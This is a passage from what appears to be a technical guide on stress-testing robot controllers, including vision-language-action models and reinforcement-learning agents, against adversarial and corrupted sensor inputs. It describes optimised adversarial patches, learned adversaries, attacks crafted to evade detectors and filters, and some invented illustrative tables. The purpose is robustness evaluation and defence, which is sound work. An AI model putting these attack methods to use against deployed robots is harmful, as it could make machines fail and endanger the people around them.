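| Long | 0 | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% | 77 |
| Long | 1 | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% | 75 |
| Long | 2 | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% | 74 |
| Long | 5 | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% | 69 |
| Goal | 0 | 96.8% | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 93 |
| Goal | 1 | 93.5% | 96.7% | 94.6% | 97.8% | 92 |
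| Goal | 2 | 75.0% | 92.4% | 95.7% | 96.7% | 92 |
| Goal | 5 | 39.3% | 85.4% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 89 |

After five chunks on LIBERO-Long, 25 of the 69 attacked runs finished, against 60 of the 69 fixed-direction runs. The difference is 50.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 37.7 to 62.3), and on LIBERO-Goal it is 46.1 points. The attacked runs did worse than the fixed-direction runs on all ten LIBERO-Long tasks and on nine of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, and tied on the other, so a few unusual tasks can't explain the result.

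Wu and colleagues started with 100 episodes per suite and kept one at a given exposure only if every version still had a valid state to resume from. The clean version finished every episode they kept, although the controller's ordinary success rate on LIBERO-Long is 91%. The 36.2% recovery rate therefore covers only episodes the controller would otherwise have completed, and the rate over all episodes could differ.

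The five chunks, or two seconds, also leave out any exposure to the patch before onset. On LIBERO-Long the median onset came at step 58, so the patch had probably been in view for over two seconds before the count began. Its effects in that time were too small to qualify as an onset, but they may explain why the attacked runs were already 14 points behind the fixed-direction runs at zero chunks. On LIBERO-Goal the median onset was at step 10, the earliest point tested, and the gap at zero chunks was only 3 points.

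### What the matched controls rule out

The random-patch runs show that covering part of the view does little lasting harm, and the deviation-matched runs show that large command errors don't explain the result either. The fixed-direction runs test whether the cause is errors that keep pointing the same way. Such errors add up, as the constant offset did on the one-variable plant, and the errors from the optimised patch did tend to point the same way. Their cosine similarity from one chunk to the next averaged 0.813 on LIBERO-Long, compared with 0.370 for the random patch (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). But the errors in the fixed-direction runs all point the same way, and 87% of those runs still recovered.

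Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified why the optimised patch is so harmful. One possible explanation is that the patch pushes the arm in a harmful direction, while a random direction may be harmless. The controls also match the patch only in the average error over the parts of a command. A command to this arm has three numbers for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper. An error concentrated in the gripper number could make the arm let go of an object, whereas a random direction would usually spread the same total error over all seven numbers.

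An extra control could test this by adding the command errors recorded in one attacked episode to the clean commands in another episode of the same task. The errors would keep their sizes, directions and distribution across the seven command numbers, but they wouldn't depend on what the arm was doing in the new episode. If these runs recovered as rarely as the attacked ones, the errors the patch typically causes would be enough to explain the harm. If most of them recovered, the harm would depend on how the patch interacts with each scene.

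Testers who build such controls should log the commands the robot executes. Wu and colleagues match the errors in size before the simulator clips commands to their permitted range, so the executed errors may still differ.

Jo and colleagues plotted the states that their simulated arm passed through and found that a locked joint led to clearly different states than random noise on the commands did. A controller that can return from one set of states may not be able to return from the other, which is another reason to doubt that errors of equal size are interchangeable.

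Wu and colleagues also tested the older OpenVLA model, which shares most of its network with OpenVLA-OFT but produces commands differently. Here they compared the attack only with the random patch. After a period equal to five chunks, 3.0% of the attacked runs had recovered, against 42.4% of the random-patch runs. The confidence interval for this difference is wide, from 24.2 to 57.6 points, because only 33 episodes qualified. All these experiments used one family of patches in simulation, with the patch added digitally to the images. A printed patch would appear to change shape as the camera moved, and nobody has shown that it would have the same lasting effect.

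### Saving and restoring a run exactly

These comparisons depend on restorable checkpoints, saved records from which a run can resume exactly as it would have continued. Simulators usually offer a function for saving the state, but it may not save everything. Wu and colleagues found that the standard LIBERO snapshot leaves out three things:

- **The gripper's internal command.** Without it, the first command after resuming changed by as much as 0.148 on the controller's normalised scale.
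- **The observation at the moment of saving.** The controller's next command depends on this observation, and a newly generated one may not be identical.
- **Variables that set the position and appearance of fixtures in the scene.** Without them, some pixels changed by up to 198 of the 255 brightness levels, even though the saved physical state was identical.

A pixel change of that size is itself a sensor corruption, and it occurs just when the observations are supposed to become clean. A tester who didn't know about it could blame the attack for failures that the test software caused.

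A replay check exposes these omissions. The tester saves a checkpoint during a run, lets the run finish, then restores the checkpoint and continues with the same controller, inputs and random state. The check passes only if the second run issues exactly the same commands, ends at the same step and has the same outcome. Comparing outcomes alone is not enough, because two runs can follow different paths and both succeed. The replays by Wu and colleagues passed once the three missing items were restored. If the controller has memory, the checkpoint must also include its recurrent state or stored frames, and any running averages in the surrounding software.

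A replay check can't detect a setup error that is present in both runs. OpenVLA-OFT needs a modified version of a common software library, and the modified and ordinary versions have the same version number. Before running any attacks, Wu and colleagues confirmed that their installation reproduced the controller's published success rates.

### Runs that are stuck and runs that are slow

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, every failed run ended because it ran out of steps, and no object left the workspace. On LIBERO-Long, the arm touched the scene for more steps under attack (8.9 on average) than with the random patch (3.9) or in clean runs (0.5). But on LIBERO-Goal, recovery fell just as far even though the arm made almost no contact in any condition. The results therefore don't show that the patch causes irreversible damage.

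Every version had the same number of steps left, and the clean runs always finished from that point in the episode, so a robot in a normal state had enough time. But a displaced robot may need longer, because it has to undo the displacement before it can carry on. For example, after seven bad steps the capped plant counts as a failure if it is allowed 30 clean steps, but it would recover with 31.

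The tester can separate slow runs from stuck ones by resuming every failed run with several times the normal time limit and recording when it finishes. The control runs need the same extension. If the attacked runs reach the same success rate as the controls, the corruption only slowed them down. If their success rate levels off below that of the controls, the remaining robots are stuck, at least under this controller. Starting a reference controller from the same checkpoints can show whether some of those states were recoverable.

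### How long bad readings stay in memory

Wu and colleagues could set memory aside because their controller has none. For controllers that have one, Zhang, Tan and colleagues include a useful formula in *ARB4WM*. It approximates how small errors in past images affect the controller's present output. With some factors combined, it is

Δu_t ≈ Σ_{k≤t} H · A_t · A_{t−1} ⋯ A_{k+1} · B_k · δ_k.

Here δ_k is the error in the image at step k, and B_k describes how strongly it enters the memory. Each A describes what one memory update does to an error already stored. H converts the stored error into a change in the output, Δu_t. After the release, every new δ is zero, so the A factors determine what happens to the old errors.

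If each update shrinks a stored error to 0.9 of its size, the error halves in about seven steps and falls to 1% of its original size in 44. With a factor of 0.99, it takes 69 steps to halve and 459 to fall to 1%. At 50 steps a second, 459 steps take just over nine seconds, three times the recovery deadline in the walking robot's specification.

Some controllers' only memory is a stack of the last k frames. Once k clean frames have arrived, the stack contains no corrupted ones, however long the corruption lasted. If the walking robot's half-second of memory is a stack of 25 frames, it is clean half a second after the corruption ends.

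Testers can directly measure how differences shrink in a recurrent memory. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran two copies of the same system from slightly different starting points and averaged the logarithm of the factor by which the difference grew or shrank at each step. An average of −0.105 means the difference shrinks by about 10% per step. Over 1,000 steps, their trained controllers mostly had negative averages, so differences shrank, while untrained networks had positive ones. They also added random noise to the memory but not to the environment. Most controllers soon returned to their normal pattern, but some took much longer in two video games with moving enemies or prey.

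In another of their experiments, correct observations did not repair the memory. They gave a controller 100,000 different random memories and repeated the same recorded sequence of observations to each one for 1,000 steps. Many memories settled into stable patterns, but most of those patterns produced the wrong actions. So, as with the capped plant, a memory's errors may die out only if they start small enough. The evidence comes from mazes and video games, and random memories may not resemble those a faulty sensor produces. The recorded observations also stayed the same when the controller acted wrongly, whereas in a real run they would change. Still, a tester shouldn't assume that every recurrent memory will clear if the robot waits long enough.

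An empty memory may harm a controller less than a false one. In *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025), the controllers of simulated walking robots received a memory of zeros for the first 100 steps of each episode. The robots moved poorly during those steps, but afterwards they earned as much reward per step as usual.

### Why the timing of an attack doesn't identify the cause

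In *ARB4WM*, first-half attacks generally do more harm, which Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute to errors that remain in the agent's memory. But a controller without memory can show the same pattern. Suppose the capped plant earns one point for each of 20 steps that ends with x within 1 of zero. If the offset of 1 covers the first ten steps, the plant scores 7, because x passes −1 at the eighth step and never comes back. If the offset covers the last ten, the plant scores 17.

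Their formula also doesn't show how much of the harm comes through memory, because it includes only errors that enter through altered images and omits the plant's displacement. To find out, a tester has to change the memory without changing the plant.

### Crossing the plant with the memory

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) contains the nearest precedent. The controller used a recurrent memory to adapt to the particular hand and cube. In 10,000 simulated trials, the researchers interrupted the controller after its tenth and thirtieth successful flips of the cube. Wiping the memory without changing the hand or cube slowed the next flip but hardly ever caused a failure. Changing the physics, such as friction, without wiping the memory also slowed the controller and caused more failures. The researchers suggest that the controller was still acting on what it had learned about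 the old physics.

They also broke a random joint partway through some trials. Those hands never performed quite as well as hands with a joint broken from the start. The controller may have "locked in" information about a working hand, or it may have had less time to learn about the broken one. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

None of these trials combined a displaced plant with a memory full of false readings. The test proposed below does, but it is not an established method. It needs a simulator with restorable checkpoints.

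1. Run the controller with corrupted observations for k steps, and save a checkpoint at the release. This gives the disturbed plant and the disturbed memory. Log the true observations and the executed commands along the way.
2. Take a second copy of the controller, with the memory it had before the corruption began, and feed it the logged true observations. Don't let its commands reach the plant. It ends up with a clean memory of the same disturbed run. If the memory also stores past commands, as a Dreamer agent's does, feed it the commands that the plant executed.
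3. Run the controller from the same start without corruption, which gives the clean plant and a clean memory of the clean run. Meanwhile, feed a disconnected copy the same observations with the corruption added. This gives a disturbed memory that fits the clean plant.
4. Continue from all four combinations of plant and memory, with clean observations and the same time allowance.

Step 2 replays the disturbed run because a memory taken from the clean run would describe a plant in a different state. *VariBAD* (2019) suggests that such a mismatch can itself hurt performance. One method it compared did worse when the simulated runner was suddenly returned to the start while the method's memory was kept, and the paper hypothesizes that the jump disrupted that memory.

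The tester can check the replay in step 2 by feeding the copy the corrupted observations. This should reproduce the disturbed memory exactly, and if it doesn't, the replay is missing something. In step 3, an attack optimised for the disturbed run may be less effective on the clean run, so the tester should optimise it again against the disconnected copy.

The capped plant can serve as an example if its controller now acts on the average of its last four readings and the offset of 1 lasts for seven steps. The plant still reaches −0.949 at the release, because the motor pushes at full strength in the wrong direction throughout. The table shows what happens next.

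| | Clean memory | Disturbed memory |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean plant (x = 0)** | Stays at zero | Drifts to −0.331, then is within 0.1 for good from step 11 |
| **Disturbed plant (x = −0.949)** | Is within 0.1 for good from step 35 | Never recovers |

The displaced plant and the false memory prevent recovery only in combination. At the release, the new reading of −0.949 is correct, but the three stored readings are false: 0.536, 0.389 and 0.228. The average of all four is 0.051, so the controller pushes slightly the wrong way, and the plant moves to −1.074, beyond the point of no return. The memory would have been clean three steps later. Even a memory that clears quickly can therefore determine whether the plant recovers when it is near its limit.

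With a real controller, the tester would repeat the test from many starts and compare recovery rates. The next table gives invented results for the walking robot from 100 starts, with the normal 3-second deadline and an extended 30-second deadline.

| Plant | Memory | Recovered within 3 s | Recovered within 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 98 | 98 |
| Clean | Disturbed | 90 | 97 |
| Disturbed | Clean | 70 | 78 |
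| Disturbed | Disturbed | 35 | 52 |

In the bottom row, 17 of the robots that missed the 3-second deadline recovered later, so they were slow rather than stuck. With a clean memory, the number of robots that recover from the disturbed plant within 3 seconds rises from 35 to 70, so a perfect repair of the memory at the release would double the recovery rate. Of the 30 robots that would still miss the deadline, at most eight would recover with more time. The other 22 don't recover within 30 seconds even with a clean memory, and for nearly all of them the likely cause is the displacement of the plant.

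The effect of the false memory depends on the state of the plant, so neither has a fixed percentage of the blame. With the false memory, 8 fewer runs recover within 3 seconds when the plant is clean and 35 fewer when it is displaced, because a few wrong commands do more harm to a robot that is already off balance. A tester who tried the false memory only on a clean plant would have concluded that it hardly mattered. Every row uses the same 100 starts, so the tester can also list the starts whose outcome changes when the memory is clean. That list would show any starts where the clean memory made the outcome worse, which the totals could hide.

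### Repairing the memory, and intervening in time

A robot in service can't replay its true observations, because it never had them. If the crossed test shows that memory is the problem, the simplest repair is to wipe the memory when the sensors return to normal. The robot hand tolerated this well, but a controller that relies on memory to stay upright might not, so the tester should add a row to the test for the controller with its memory wiped.

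Another option is to rebuild the memory from estimates. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) describes vehicles that record their estimated physical states when not under attack, then use these records to reconstruct their current state after an attack. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024), a survey, describes replacing flawed readings with a state calculated from a model of how the machine moves. Both methods restore an estimate of the plant's state, but feeding such estimates to a network's memory would need its own test. A slow bias could also enter the trusted records before anyone notices it, so the 2022 method uses a recording window long enough for its detector to catch a slow attack within it.

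If the displaced plant is the problem, the defence has to act before the plant has moved too far. Results from Wu and colleagues suggest there may be little time. Suppose a defence removes the patch completely and at least 90% of runs must recover. On LIBERO-Goal, removing the patch one chunk (0.4 seconds) after onset meets this target, with 93.5% of runs recovering, but removing it after two chunks does not, with 75.0%. On LIBERO-Long, only 77.9% recover even when the patch is removed at onset.

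Wu and colleagues also tested a defence that leaves the patch in view. They trained a small set of extra weights, called a recovery adapter, on states produced by earlier attacks. The adapter learned to output the same commands for an image with the patch as the original controller would for the clean image. The next table shows success rates against new patches when the adapter took over one or five chunks after the onset. It also includes results for ordinary adversarial training, in which the controller learned from expert demonstrations with patches pasted onto the images.

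| Suite | Defence | After 1 chunk | After 5 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | None | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Long | Recovery adapter | 47.4% | 20.5% |
| Long | Adversarial training | 48.7% | 21.8% |
| Goal | None | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Goal | Recovery adapter | 88.1% | 39.3% |
| Goal | Adversarial training | 85.7% | 45.2% |

A delay of four chunks (1.6 seconds) more than halved the adapter's successes on both suites. The choice between the two defences made little difference, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that theirs is better. There were only 26 eligible episodes on LIBERO-Long and 28 on LIBERO-Goal, run with three training seeds, so small gaps in the table mean little.

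The five-chunk delay also leaves less time to finish the task, so some of the runs that failed after it may have been slow rather than stuck. The experiment switches the adapter on at a preset moment, but a real robot would first have to detect the attack. Detection time adds to the delay, so a tester should measure it from the start of the corruption and then look up the recovery rate for the total delay.

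## Why fixed perturbations overstate robustness

A fixed perturbation is a corruption that the tester chose without reference to the controller, such as random noise, a constant bias or a stored set of altered images. A controller can pass many such tests and still fail under an untested corruption of the same size, partly because the tests cover only a few of the ways the readings could be wrong. Engineers also tend to improve a controller until it passes the tests they have, which may leave the underlying weakness in place.

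### How little random noise covers

Suppose a controller multiplies each of its n readings by a weight and adds up the results to get its command. If an attacker can alter each reading by up to ε, the largest possible change in the command is

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

The attacker achieves it by pushing every reading in whichever direction its weight makes harmful. Random errors, drawn independently and uniformly between −ε and ε, mostly cancel. The change they cause has a standard deviation of only

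ε√((w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)/3).

With one reading, the worst case is √3, or about 1.7, times this typical random change, and with n readings of equal weight, it is √(3n) times. The ratio would be 18 for Ant, the simulated four-legged robot, which has 111 readings, and 111 for a grey image of 64 × 64 pixels. On Ant, even half of the worst case is nine standard deviations from the mean, so running the noise test for longer would not realistically produce a change that large.

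For small input changes, a neural network often behaves roughly like a weighted sum. Failure also usually takes more than one bad command. The capped plant took eight bad readings in a row to fail, and random errors are unlikely to all be harmful over a long run.

A constant bias keeps its direction, but the tester has to choose that direction. There are 2¹¹¹ ways to push each of Ant's 111 readings up or down by the full budget, so a test that tries, say, twenty of them could miss the most harmful ones.

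This arithmetic doesn't show that any particular controller has a dangerous direction. If all the weights are small, the controller is safe in every direction, and a noise test gives the right answer. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much fixed tests overstate robustness. The robot arm described earlier succeeded 80% of the time with a random patch in view and 9% of the time with an optimised one, which suggests that the difference can be large.

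### The record of image classifiers

Researchers first learned this lesson from image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 machine-learning conference that were presented, without mathematical proof, as able to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they made the network's gradients useless to an attacker, so standard attacks failed even though harmful changes still existed. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks for each defence and defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

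After that, papers proposing new defences often included adaptive attacks in their evaluations. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked thirteen defences whose developers had tried to do this, and defeated them all. The result shows that an attack described as adaptive can still be weak. It doesn't show that every defence of the time was broken, because they chose the thirteen for their teaching value.

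### Learned adversaries against simulated robots

An attacker can also plan ahead against a controller. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a second neural network to choose the false readings. This adversary sees the true state, alters each reading by up to ε, and earns a point for every point the controller loses. It can therefore learn to choose false readings that do no immediate harm but lead to a fall later.

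They compared it with random noise and four earlier attacks on four simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, and Ant and HalfCheetah from the earlier tests. They tested each robot with an ordinary controller, trained with PPO, and a robust one, trained to change its commands as little as possible when the readings change slightly. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes. The fifth column shows the lowest return under any of the four earlier attacks.

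| Robot and budget | Training | No attack | Random noise | Strongest earlier attack | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | Ordinary | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | Robust | 3,705 | 2,710 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | Ordinary | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | Robust | 4,487 | 4,867 | 3,668 | 2,908 |
| Ant, 0.15 | Ordinary | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 |
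| Ant, 0.15 | Robust | 4,292 | 4,986 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | Ordinary | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | Robust | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,283 | 3,028 |

The ordinary Ant controller kept 93% of its return under random noise. Under the learned adversary, with the same budget, it walked backwards.

The robust controllers are a more interesting test of the argument because they had already been trained to resist attacks. On Walker2d, the robust controller kept at least 82% of its clean return under the earlier attacks but only 65% under the learned adversary. On Ant, the figure fell from 79% to 59%. On Hopper, an earlier attack had already caused most of the loss, and the learned adversary added almost nothing. The robust HalfCheetah controller kept 83% of its return under the learned adversary. Robust training did improve the controllers, but the earlier attacks overstated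 the improvement on only some of the robots.

The results also depend heavily on which of the four earlier attacks the tester uses. The critic attack uses a network's estimate of future reward to pick the false reading. The four robust controllers kept between 99% and 112% of their clean returns under this attack, so a tester who used no other would have declared them all immune.

Training against the same attack didn't produce a reliable defence either. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained controllers on observations altered by the critic attack, then recorded each controller's lowest score under any of six kinds of attack. The controller trained this way scored 291 on Hopper, compared with 636 for the ordinary one, and 733 on Walker2d, compared with 1,086. It did somewhat better than the ordinary controller on the other two robots.

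### Why a large command error isn't the worst one

One of the earlier attacks, which picks whichever false reading changes the command most, left the ordinary Ant controller with a return of 1,759, far above −872. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) uses a small grid to explain why such attacks are weak. The best and worst routes pass through the same square and leave it in the same direction. An attack that always pushes the controller away from its preferred action keeps it from taking that step, and so from reaching the worst outcome. Similarly, an attacker who wants a robot to fall down a staircase should leave it alone while it is walking towards the stairs.

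Their own attack first trains a policy to do the task as badly as possible, then alters the observations so that the real controller imitates it. Against the ordinary controllers released by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, it reduced Hopper's return to 112, compared with 637 under the learned adversary. The return fell to −30 instead of 880 on Walker2d, with a budget of 0.15, and to −841 instead of −493 on Ant. On HalfCheetah, the learned adversary remained stronger, reducing the return to −658, compared with −315 under the new attack. They didn't run the new attack on the robust controllers for these four robots.

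The two papers also report different results for the older attacks, which is relevant to the common objection that results from adaptive testing are hard to reproduce. At the same budget on Ant, the learned adversary lowered the score to −872 in the first paper and to −493 when Qiaoben and colleagues ran it. Another attack left Hopper with 794 points in the first paper and 2,808 in the second, at nearly equal budgets (0.075 and 0.07). Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried several settings for both attacks and reported the most damaging result, which may explain much of the difference.

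The objection is fair, but it doesn't make the fixed test more trustworthy. Each attack result is an upper limit on the controller's worst-case return, up to sampling error, because a stronger attack could only lower the measured return. If two teams get 794 and 2,808 for the same controller, the lower figure is more informative. Saving the trained adversary, its settings and its random seeds lets another team repeat the attack, although that team may still find a stronger one.

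*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the field developed from there. In its account, the robust training method of 2020 was too weak against later attacks because its designers had no practical way to build an adversary that considered long-term reward. The learned adversary filled that gap in 2021, but it struggled with observations as large as images. In 2022, other researchers split the adversary into one part that decides which wrong action to cause and another that calculates the change to the image that will cause it. Controllers that looked robust in 2020 thus faced stronger attacks within two years, and new training methods followed.

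Nakanishi and colleagues point out that training a controller and its adversary in turn takes twice as many steps in the environment, and their method aims to avoid the extra steps. Testing a finished controller takes less computation because only the adversary has to learn, but it still takes much more than adding noise.

### A walking robot that passed its push tests

*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared standard tests with a trained adversary on ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The first experiment applied forces to the robot's body rather than falsifying its sensor readings. A simulated robot walked on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second, and each test could push it with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. The four standard tests were a constant push of random size and direction, random pushes every two seconds, pushes of maximum size in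 random directions every two seconds, and a single random push lasting 0.2 seconds.

None of these tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials. The adversary, which could vary its push at every step within the same limit, toppled the robot every time. The tests show that random pushes rarely topple this robot, but they don't rule out falls from a well-timed series of pushes.

People also had trouble finding the weakness. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the robot with joysticks. The volunteers could also override the robot's sideways and turning commands. Only three succeeded, and their robots stayed up for between 4.0 and 11.5 seconds on average. An adversary limited to five changes a second, without access to the joint readings, toppled the robot in 1.38 seconds. A controller that most people with a background in robotics can't topple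 by hand may still be easy to topple.

Fixing the weakness found by one attack can leave other weaknesses in place. In a further experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a controller with pushes from the front and back only. An adversary soon toppled the robot by pushing it to one side. After further training against that adversary, the robot resisted pushes to that side but not to the other, and a second adversary exploited this. Rerunning only the first attack after the repair would have made the robot seem more robust than it was.

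### When the false reading is small and realistic

The second experiment is closer to a sensor test. It used a controller that had proved reliable on rough ground during a mission in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition in tunnels and caves. The adversary could add up to 3° of error to the robot's estimate of its orientation, send false velocity commands of up to 0.5 metres per second, and press on the feet with up to 15 newtons.

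None of these three attacks alone toppled the robot, but any two together did. The controller therefore passed an adaptive test of orientation errors within 3°, and it would be wrong to call it "vulnerable to small sensor errors". It fell when those errors were combined with hostile commands or forces.

The researchers then tried the combination of false orientation and false commands on the real robot. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance, as it had in simulation, and the test was stopped early to protect the hardware. When they scaled the same errors down to 2°, the robot stayed up both in simulation and in reality. The smallest error at which this attack succeeds is therefore between 2° and 3°, though an adversary trained specifically for 2° might have done better.

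The study also helps answer the objection that worst cases are too improbable to matter. Adversaries often learn to jump between the largest positive and largest negative error, which real sensors seldom do. Shi and colleagues therefore penalised abrupt changes and limited each one to a tenth of the maximum per step. They also measured the robot's orientation errors during an indoor walk. These peaked at almost 3°, so the size of the false reading was realistic.

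The timing of the adaptive attack is unrealistic. In service, the estimator's errors aren't timed to the robot's movements to make it fall, and the operator doesn't send hostile commands at the same moment. The paper calls the risk of such failures in operation "non-negligible" but doesn't estimate it, and also describes this controller's real failures as rare. To find out how often ordinary sensor errors will make the robot fall, a tester should use realistic errors and count the falls.

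The objection is much weaker when there is an attacker. An attacker doesn't choose errors at random, so an error sequence that would occur once in a million years of normal service may occur on the first day of an attack. Errors from natural faults aren't always independent from step to step either. A gyroscope that has developed a bias keeps it, and if the controller is weak against errors in that direction, the bias will degrade its performance at every step.

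After further training in which 5% of the disturbances came from the adversary, the same controller resisted newly trained adversaries with orientation errors of up to 5°, and its accuracy in following commands hardly changed. Resistance to new adversaries is better evidence of a repair than resistance to the old attack would have been. But each adversary tends to settle on one strategy, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not find every weakness.

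In simulation, similar attacks also succeeded against a conventional controller that plans its movements from a model of a robot's mechanics, so the problem isn't limited to neural networks.

### A defence that did better against a better-informed attacker

Some defences leave the controller unchanged and try to clean up its observations. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) puts two networks in front of the controller. The detector reconstructs each observation using patterns learned from normal sequences, and raises an alarm if the reconstruction differs too much from the original. The denoiser then replaces the flagged observation with an estimate of the true one.

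The first tests of the defence used attackers who didn't know about it, and covered five simulated robots, two controllers for each and four attacks. The defence raised the return in every case, often by a lot. Its denoiser was trained on only two of the attacks but also worked well against the other two. A defence built from known attacks can therefore be useful against some unfamiliar ones.

They then gave the attacker access to the detector and denoiser. The new attacks were designed to mislead the controller without triggering the detector. The next table shows four of the 40 results. The last column is the return under the unaware attack, adjusted by the published percentage change. "Command error" attacks are meant to change the command as much as possible, and "predicted reward" attacks are meant to cause actions with a low predicted reward.

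| Controller and attack | No attack, with defence | Attack, no defence | Unaware attack, with defence | Change under aware attack | Aware attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (TD3), command error | 5,804 | 603 | 3,516 | −28% | about 2,530 |
| Ant (PPO), command error | 5,538 | −351 | 5,404 | −24% | about 4,110 |
| Ant (PPO), predicted reward | 5,538 | −157 | 1,042 | +40% | about 1,460 |
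| Hopper (TD3), command error | 3,506 | 390 | 2,219 | +63% | about 3,620 |

Returns rose in 23 of the 40 cases, stayed the same in one and fell in 16, by at most 28%. In the last row, the aware attack did no visible damage.

An aware attacker can always use the unaware attack, so the best aware attack must lower the return at least as much. The rises in return therefore show that these aware attacks were poorly optimised. Hopper's worst known return in that row is 2,219, so quoting 3,620 as its score under adaptive attack would overstate its robustness by 63%.

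The right figure is each controller's lowest return under any attack, aware or not. Across all eight results per controller, including the aware attacks lowered this figure for only four of the ten controllers, by 6% to 17%. The defence may be hard to defeat, or nobody may have attacked it well yet.

Xiong, Eappen and colleagues suggest that the attacks struggled because the defence's networks contain randomness and because it is difficult to fool the detector and the controller together. The difficulty of fooling both may reflect real protection. The randomness deserves more suspicion, because it is one of the features that made attacks on image classifiers look weaker than they were. Athalye and colleagues overcame it by averaging the gradients over many random draws. These results alone don't show which explanation is right, so a tester who saw such rises should improve the attack before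 judging the defence.

### Filtering the camera image

A simpler defence filters each camera image before it reaches the controller. In *ARB4WM*, the June 2026 benchmark of Dreamer agents, Zhang, Tan and colleagues tested three filters on eight tasks. JPEG compression discards fine detail, a median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and the third filter adds Gaussian noise to try to mask the attack.

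They measure the benefit with a recovery score:

Rec = (R_def − R_atk)/(R_clean − R_atk).

R_clean is the return without an attack, R_atk is the return under attack without the filter, and R_def is the return under attack with the filter. A score of 1 means the filter restored the clean return, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative score means it made things worse. The adaptive gap is the average score against an attacker unaware of the filter minus the average score against one that accounts for it.

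In this formula, "recovery" means the performance that the filter regains while the attack continues. It doesn't measure how the plant behaves after the attack ends, so a controller could score 0.9 and never return to normal, or score 0 and return to normal within a second.

Against unaware attackers, JPEG compression and median filtering regained the most performance. Both lost much of this benefit when the attacker optimised the perturbation to survive the filter. Gaussian noise had a smaller adaptive gap only because it had regained little against unaware attackers, and its score was sometimes negative. The invented example below shows how this happens, with a clean return of 900 and an attacked return of 300.

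| Filter | Return, unaware attacker | Score | Return, aware attacker | Score | Adaptive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 660 | 0.60 | 420 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Gaussian noise | 330 | 0.05 | 312 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The gap measures how much the unaware test overstated a filter's benefit, but the return under the aware attack is a better basis for choosing a filter. Gaussian noise has the smallest gap, yet JPEG compression gives the higher return against both attackers.

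The recovery score is also misleading when an attack does little harm. If the clean return is 900, the attacked return 890 and the filtered return 870, the score is −2, although the filter lowered the return by only 20 points. A few results like this, from small attack budgets, can dominate an average. Testers who use the score should also publish the three returns, along with the return when the filter runs without an attack, which the formula leaves out.

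The benefit of filtering also varied between tasks, and was largest when a robot arm had to slide a plate and smallest when the agent had to balance a pole on a cart. Zhang, Tan and colleagues suggest that the plate and table remain recognisable after filtering, but that the filter can blur the thin pole, whose exact angle the controller needs. A filter that improves average performance over many tasks could therefore still be harmful on the one machine the tester cares about.

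### Whether attackers really have this much access

The aware attackers in *ARB4WM* are white-box. Few real attackers would have that much access, but such tests may not be too harsh, because some strong attacks don't need the controller's weights. The adversary of Zhang, Chen and colleagues learns by trial and error, without access to the controller's internals. It does need the true state of the plant and many practice runs, which an attacker could get with a copy of the controller and a good simulator.

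An attacker may also be able to develop perturbations on a similar controller. In another experiment, Zhang, Tan and colleagues optimised perturbations on one Dreamer agent and fed the altered images to the other three in a simulated arm-reaching task. They measured damage as 1 minus the normalised area under the severity curve. The average damage to the other agents was about 0.76 for perturbations made on Dreamer-InfoNCE and about 0.55 for those made on the original Dreamer.

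These figures probably overstate the attacker's success. All four agents share a basic design, and the researchers trained them on the same tasks with the same settings. The measure also counts any points an agent would have lost without an attack. But when a company adapts a public model to its own robot, an attacker may likewise have a similar model to practise on.

White-box tests are useful even if white-box attackers are rare, because access to the weights partly makes up for the tester having only a few weeks when an attacker may have years. Testing against the realistic attacker from the specification still gives a better estimate of the immediate danger.

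### What fixed tests are still good for

Fixed tests are the right tool for natural faults, because dirt on a lens or a loose cable doesn't adapt to the controller. If the sizes and durations of the faults come from service records, a fixed test can estimate how often the robot will fail in ordinary use, which an adaptive attack can't do.

Fixed perturbations are also good regression checks. After every change to the controller, an engineer can run the same stored corruptions from the same starting states and see within minutes whether something has broken. Saved adversarial perturbations belong in this set too, as long as nobody mistakes them for an adaptive test. They don't adapt to the changed controller, which may have a weakness in a direction they don't cover.

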